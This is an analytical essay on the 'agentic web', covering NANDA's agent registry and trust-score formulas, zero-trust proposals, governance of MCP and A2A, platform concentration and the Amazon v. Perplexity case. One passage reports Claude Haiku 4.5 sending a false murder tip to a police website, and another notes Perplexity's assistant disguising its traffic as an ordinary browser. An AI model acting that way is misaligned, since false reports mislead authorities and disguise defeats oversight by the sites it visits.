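Balija and colleagues also want to give every agent a trust score. It would be based on how well the agent follows written policies, any signs of unusual behavior, and signed records of its completed work, with weights that depend on the job. Agents with high scores would rank higher in searches and face fewer checks.

The paper gives two formulas for trust between agents, and both have the same mistake. Let *wᵢⱼ* be the trust that agent *i* places in agent *j*. The simpler formula is

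score of *i* = (1/*dᵢ*) Σ *wᵢⱼ*

where the sum covers the *dᵢ* agents that *i* trusts. Balija and colleagues describe this as the average trust that *i* receives, but it is the average trust that *i* gives. An agent could raise its score by praising everybody.

The second formula lets trust pass along a chain of agents, much as Google's PageRank does with links between web pages:

**T** = *α*W**T** + (1 − *α*)**e**

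**T** is the list of scores, W holds the trust weights with each row scaled to add up to 1, **e** is the list of starting scores, and *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the trust weights count. The formula applies W in the wrong direction, so each agent's score depends on the scores of the agents it trusts rather than the agents that trust it. The paper suggests, as one option, giving all agents the same starting score. They would then all end with the same score, because the average of equal numbers is that number.

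Swapping the rows and columns of W would correct the direction, but a fraudster could still create thousands of agents that vouch for one another. One defense is to give starting trust only to vetted agents, which requires someone to choose them.

As evidence from real use, Balija and colleagues report 99.9% compliance in healthcare applications and more than $250,000 in monthly transactions on a marketplace run by Synergetics. They don't explain how they measured compliance or how many agents the compliance figure covers. They also report that 73% of "high-consciousness agents" operate in decentralized environments, without explaining how consciousness was measured. The paper heavily promotes the products of Synergetics, where co-author Raghu Bala works. These figures are not convincing evidence that the design works.

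Wang and colleagues are more practical, though they report no measurements. Their paper, whose lead author works at Cisco, applies a familiar corporate security rule, "never trust, always verify", to agents. A company's agent would check an outside agent's identity, skills, location and reputation before dealing with it. Managers could review what their own agents had done, and pause or stop them.

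The paper also proposes "Agentic SafeSearch", which might exclude agents with political content and require a "kid-safe" certificate. The certificate requirement is the safer filter because an agent without a certificate fails it. Content flags can be self-declared, so a political agent could pass by leaving out the flag. The proposal also assumes that the Index can search by ability and hold reputation scores, but *Beyond DNS* keeps the Index's records too small for that.

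Wang and colleagues warn about "newly seen agents", which have no track record, but don't say how to handle them. The Lisbon company's agent would be one of these. Balija and colleagues would start with closed industry groups whose members already know each other, such as groups of banks. That approach wouldn't help a two-person tour company.

### What signatures and registries can't do

Even if all these parts worked, a signature on AgentFacts would show who made a claim, not whether it is true. An auditor can put a valid signature on a careless report. Each client also has to decide which issuers to believe. Most people will probably leave that decision to the company that makes their assistant, which could give a few issuers a great deal of power.

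A registry also can't control agents and websites that don't use it. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune (October 2026), in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, reports that the tip was marked as spam and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The website was open to the public, so the model could use it without an entry in any agent registry, and a signed AgentFacts record would have made no difference.

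Better monitoring by Anthropic might have helped. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after this and similar incidents. The two-month delay also shows a limit of revocation targets such as five minutes, since nobody withdraws a credential until someone notices a problem.

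Vijoy Pandey, who runs Cisco's incubator Outshift, raises a different objection, that agents can exchange valid messages and still misunderstand each other. An American's assistant might book a tour for 6/7, meaning June 7, while the Lisbon company's agent reads it as July 6. Both agents would be honest and every signature valid, but nobody would meet the traveler on June 7. Cisco has a commercial interest in this argument because its IO Mapper, which Balija and colleagues describe, uses language models to translate between agents that represent the same information differently. The objection is still sound. A standard date format would prevent this mistake, but no signed description can list every assumption two agents might fail to share.

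## Keeping a few platforms from controlling the agentic web

A large marketplace could solve most of the traveler's problems without NANDA, from finding the Lisbon tour company to refunding the deposit. Raskar expects the agentic web to develop this way, and he founded NANDA partly to prevent it. In July 2026, Walsh's *Who will own the AI agent economy?* reported Raskar's forecast at MIT Sloan that "nine out of 10 paths" lead to agents consolidated under corporate control. The figure is a guess, and he offered no calculation for it. He thinks there is still time to build an open web of agents, but that it is running out.

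metacircuits' *The internet of agents will make or break democracy* (2026) relays a podcast in which Raskar described the two outcomes as curves. On the red curve, a few companies run an "agent store" and everybody uses the same accounting, legal and shopping agents. On the green curve, individuals own billions of small assistants and can earn money from them.

### AOL, phones and mainframes

In the 2026 talk, Raskar and Gorskikh compare today's agent platforms to AOL, the 1990s online service whose customers used one company's network and directory. The open web, where anyone could publish a site or write a browser without permission, overtook it. At MIT Sloan, Raskar compared an agentic web controlled by a few platforms to iOS and Android, where people with new ideas for a phone have to work within what already exists. He also said that AI is in its mainframe era, with computing concentrated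 in big data centers, and that falling costs will bring a PC era in which individuals and small organizations run their own AI.

Control could both spread, as in the PC comparison, and concentrate, as in the phone comparison. PCs reached ordinary homes while Microsoft supplied the operating system for most of them. Cheap computing would let the tour company run its own agent, but it wouldn't get that agent listed in anyone's directory.

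AOL is the most hopeful of the three comparisons, since a closed network with millions of customers lost to an open one. But the web won by offering far more than AOL did, and an open network of agents doesn't have that advantage yet. The phone comparison is closest to what Raskar fears, though phone lock-in is only partial. An iPhone owner can call an Android owner and visit the same websites. The phone makers' power comes mostly from their app stores.

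### How a host gains control

In *Upgrade or Switch*, Raskar and colleagues explain how hosting an agent could turn into controlling it. Suppose the tour company sets up its agent on a large platform, at `platform.example/lisbonwalks`:

1. The platform owns the domain, so it controls the agent's name.
2. Requests reach the platform's servers first, and those servers decrypt them. The platform can see who asks about tours and what the agent offers them.
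3. The platform can slow the agent's traffic under rules that the company never sees.
4. To deal with agents on another platform, the company depends on the two platforms agreeing on a protocol. To contact a customer's device first, it may need a notification service that ties it further to the platform.
5. If the company leaves, its address stops working. Past customers' assistants no longer know where to find it, and any credentials attached to the address lose their use.

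The paper's remedy is a cryptographic identifier that stays with the agent, such as `DID:delta-booking-v1`. A registry translates it into the agent's current address. When the company changes hosts, it updates the registry and keeps the identifier, along with the credentials attached to it.

This would make leaving easier, but a company with its own domain can already do much the same by pointing the domain at a new host, so the remedy matters most to people without their own domain. A company that left would still lose its reviews and its place in the platform's search results, and its customers would still be in the habit of looking there.

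NANDA's July 2026 draft gives up some of this independence. John, the draft's example of someone without a domain, uses his email address as his agent's name. He can move the agent to another host, but losing the mailbox means losing the name. The identifier in *Upgrade or Switch* would not have this problem.

### The 18-month window

In *Can AI Agent Startups Survive Corporate Capture* (2026), an announcement for a talk Raskar gave in London on August 21, Project NANDA predicts that big technology companies will try to turn their clouds, models, protocols and marketplaces into closed ecosystems over the next 18 months, or by February 2028. The announcement gives no evidence for this timeline. *Upgrade or Switch* estimates that building a replacement for DNS would take three to five years, so it would be ready in mid-2028 at the earliest, after the 18 months had ended. If Raskar believes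 the prediction, he has another reason to prefer the smaller plan of July 2026, which works with DNS.

The announcement lists four "choke points" without defining them. Judging by NANDA's papers, they are roughly these:

- Registry: who decides which agents a search can find.
- Credentials: whose word counts when an agent has to prove what it is.
- Interoperability: which outside agents it can exchange work with.
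- Attestation: who can vouch for the code an agent runs or for what it has done.

The announcement's best point is its suggestion that the "protocol war" may distract from an "infrastructure war", since MCP and A2A deal mainly with interoperability. Huawei's phone assistant reaches other companies' apps over A2A, but Huawei still makes both the assistant and the operating system. Sharing a protocol does help, because an app's developer needn't start again for each phone. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that WeChat, for example, is connecting to other Android phone makers' assistants in the same way. But the developer still needs each phone maker to give the app access.

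Raskar therefore advises founders to build "X for agents". Most companies build "agents for X", such as an agent for booking travel. According to Walsh, Raskar's examples of "X for agents" are discovery and identity systems, reputation services, insurance and legal help for agents that make mistakes, and tiny payments in stablecoins, which are digital currencies tied to an ordinary one.

The London announcement warns founders that a thin product built on another company's model or cloud can end up as one of that company's features. It promises to explain how startups can "own trust, coordination, discovery, governance, and transaction layers". But a startup that owned the discovery layer would be a gatekeeper too. The advice serves Raskar's larger aim only if customers can switch to a competing service and take their records with them.

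### Who governs MCP and A2A

MCP, formerly owned by Anthropic, and A2A, formerly owned by Google, now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation set up in December 2025. The new foundation had grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250 by August 2026, according to Axios.

The foundation's board controls the budget and admits new projects. Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* says that each project keeps "full autonomy" over its technical direction. Under MCP's rules, two Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, have the final say. They can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the Core Maintainers below them. Only they can propose changes to the governance rules, which then need the approval of a Linux Foundation company and two-thirds of the Core Maintainers.

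Seats belong to individuals, so Anthropic can't claim one. But *Maintainer Update* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) identifies Delimarsky as an Anthropic employee, and *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) identifies Soria Parra as another. The Core Maintainers include people from OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, who could outvote Delimarsky and Soria Parra on a governance change but couldn't override their veto.

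Seats on A2A's steering committee went to companies instead. In March 2026, before the move, A2A's governance page listed eight: Google, Microsoft, Cisco, AWS, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM. No single company could control the protocol, but no small business had a seat.

The Agentic AI Foundation's board looks similar. The foundation's eight Platinum members are AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each pays $350,000 and has a guaranteed seat, and there are no Platinum places left. Gold members pay $200,000 and elect someone to a shared seat. A company with fewer than 100 employees can join for $5,000, or $10,000 if it isn't yet in the Linux Foundation. Universities and non-profits join free but can't vote.

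Cornejo (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, a thread on a web-standards mailing list, quotes Melvin Carvalho's reaction that "it looks like a pay for access model". His description is fair about the board but wrong about the protocols, because new MCP code and specifications carry the Apache license. Anyone can use them without joining the foundation, and can start a rival version if the maintainers make bad decisions.

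Nalley, an AWS executive who became chair of the board in February, says the foundation exists to keep these technologies from "the proprietary control of a few companies". It can probably stop one company from rewriting a protocol to suit itself, which helps anyone building on MCP or A2A. But the foundation doesn't govern what its members do with their own clouds and stores. Google could comply fully with A2A and still decide which agents its assistant recommends. Raskar worries mostly about decisions like that, and neutral governance of the protocols barely affects them. The foundation has set up a working group on identity and trust, however, so its largest members may soon help shape standards for two more of his choke points, credentials and attestation.

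### Who would govern NANDA

NANDA's Index also allows for gatekeepers, because a company can list only its own store and hide the agents behind it. Raskar and colleagues chose this design in *Beyond DNS* so that companies could "decide the level of autonomy they desire". They defend this choice in *Upgrade or Switch* by arguing that companies "will not risk" deploying agents that work both inside and outside their networks unless they can control what crosses the boundary.

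The defense is convincing for a company's own agents. Nobody outside a bank needs to find its payroll agent. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) adds that clear ownership makes liability easier to assign, and that others can cut off one organization's registry without everyone agreeing. It also notes that the design puts organizations' autonomy ahead of pure decentralization.

A marketplace that lists thousands of other people's agents is harder to justify. If the tour company is listed only inside `@bigmarket`, the Index sends the traveler's assistant to that store, and the store decides how to rank the tour and what commission to take. The company could also register as `@lisbonwalks`, unless its contract with the marketplace forbids it. NANDA could require any store that lists outside sellers to let them keep a direct entry, although large stores might then refuse to join.

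It is also unclear who would run the Index. Singh and colleagues write that it is not meant to be "a universal authority". *Upgrade or Switch* mentions ICANN, which oversees internet domain names, and a federation of registries as possible models, but finds no consensus on how competing registries or countries would recognize one another's credentials. A year later, *A Global Switchboard for the Agentic Web* still listed the mechanisms for identity, trust and federation as work to be done.

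The July 2026 draft avoids a central operator by allowing many registries and letting each client choose among them. But few travelers will choose a registry, just as few choose which companies their browser trusts to issue certificates. The assistant's maker will set the default, as it probably will for credential issuers. NANDA could then succeed technically and still leave the most important choices with the largest AI companies.

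NANDA has its own corporate ties. The speaker page for Raskar and Gorskikh says Raskar founded it in 2025, with Gunjan Sinha as co-founder, and describes it as the flagship project of the Foundation for Agentic Networks, led by Chris Pease. The foundation's *NANDA Enterprise Adoption Council Summit* (2026) invited senior leaders to a private 15-seat meeting in February and said, "Your input directly shapes what comes next." Sponsors of the related research at the MIT Media Lab pay $50,000 per theme on top of their required lab membership, and may suggest research questions and write white papers with the team. A copy of Project NANDA's introductory file also offers early partners "preferential access to emerging standards", which is odd for an open project.

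None of this is evidence that sponsors control NANDA. Research needs money, and a directory that companies don't want to use would be pointless. The Cisco and Synergetics employees who helped write its papers presumably know what their customers need. But NANDA faces the same pressures as the Agentic AI Foundation, and it can't rely on being a university project to resist them. MCP's rules concentrate power, but they at least name the two people with a veto. If the Index becomes important, it will need published rules on who can remove an agent, how the agent's owner can appeal and who appoints the people deciding.

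### What open protocols did for email and search

A few companies can come to dominate even a well-governed open network. Email runs on open protocols, yet a handful of providers carry much of the world's personal mail, and a small sender's messages can land in their spam folders even when the sender does everything correctly. Anyone can publish a website, but Google handles most searches.

Chaffer's *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web* describes how search engines came to determine what people can know, marketplaces what they can buy, and social platforms what they see. Raskar cites social media, which he says half a dozen companies control, as an example of what he wants to avoid. Those companies grew up on the open web that he wants to use as a model for agents.

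Openness still helped email users. A Gmail user can write to somebody on any other service, and a business with its own domain can change email providers without changing its address. Most people never do, but the option to switch limits how badly a provider can treat them. Open protocols for agents would probably bring a similar benefit by letting people leave a platform, but they wouldn't ensure that many people had a better one to move to.

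### The case for platforms, and Amazon's fight with Perplexity

Many people will have good reasons to stay with a marketplace. It can hold a traveler's deposit until after the tour, remove a fraudulent seller from every search at once, and give the traveler one company to complain to. For a $60 walking tour, most travelers would accept a commission and fewer guides to choose from in return for an easy refund.

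Amazon made the security part of this argument in court against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that shops in a user's own Amazon account. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Amazon refused permission before Comet's release, and that Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognize and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

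Amazon said that the assistant posed as an ordinary Chrome browser, exposed customers to attacks and generated ad views that no human saw. Perplexity said that the assistant acted for the customer. On appeal, it also argued that Amazon wanted to stifle AI rivals, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). Both companies could be right. Chaffer notes that Cloudflare, which helps websites block bots, had separately documented Perplexity's "stealth" methods. But an assistant that ignores ads also threatens a business that sells them.

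On March 9, 2026, a district court barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon. It held that Amazon could refuse the assistant access even if the customer had allowed it, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). On August 4, the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban. McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) explains that the judges treated the assistant as a tool, so the customer was the one accessing Amazon. They worried that Amazon's reading of the CFAA could make ordinary users criminally liable for using agents. In September, the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

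This helps people who want to bring their own agent to a big platform, but only a little. The court limited its ruling to "access" under these laws and left Amazon free to regulate its customers through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, whose blog published McCarthy's analysis, sees a hard trade-off. People may break rules they never read if websites can enforce any barrier they like, but websites that can't do so lose a defense against hostile traffic.

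The dispute also shows that a company can support an open protocol without opening its platform to everyone who uses it. An AWS executive chairs the board of the foundation that houses MCP and A2A, while Amazon has gone to court to keep an outside agent out of its store.

NANDA wouldn't have settled the case either, because Perplexity's assistant could already find Amazon, and Amazon knew whose assistant it was. A signed AgentFacts record would have ended the argument about disguise, but it would also have let Amazon identify which visitor to block. Chaffer would let customers decide whom an agent acts for and platforms decide where it may go. Under that rule, Amazon could identify the assistant, confirm that the customer had sent it, and still block it.
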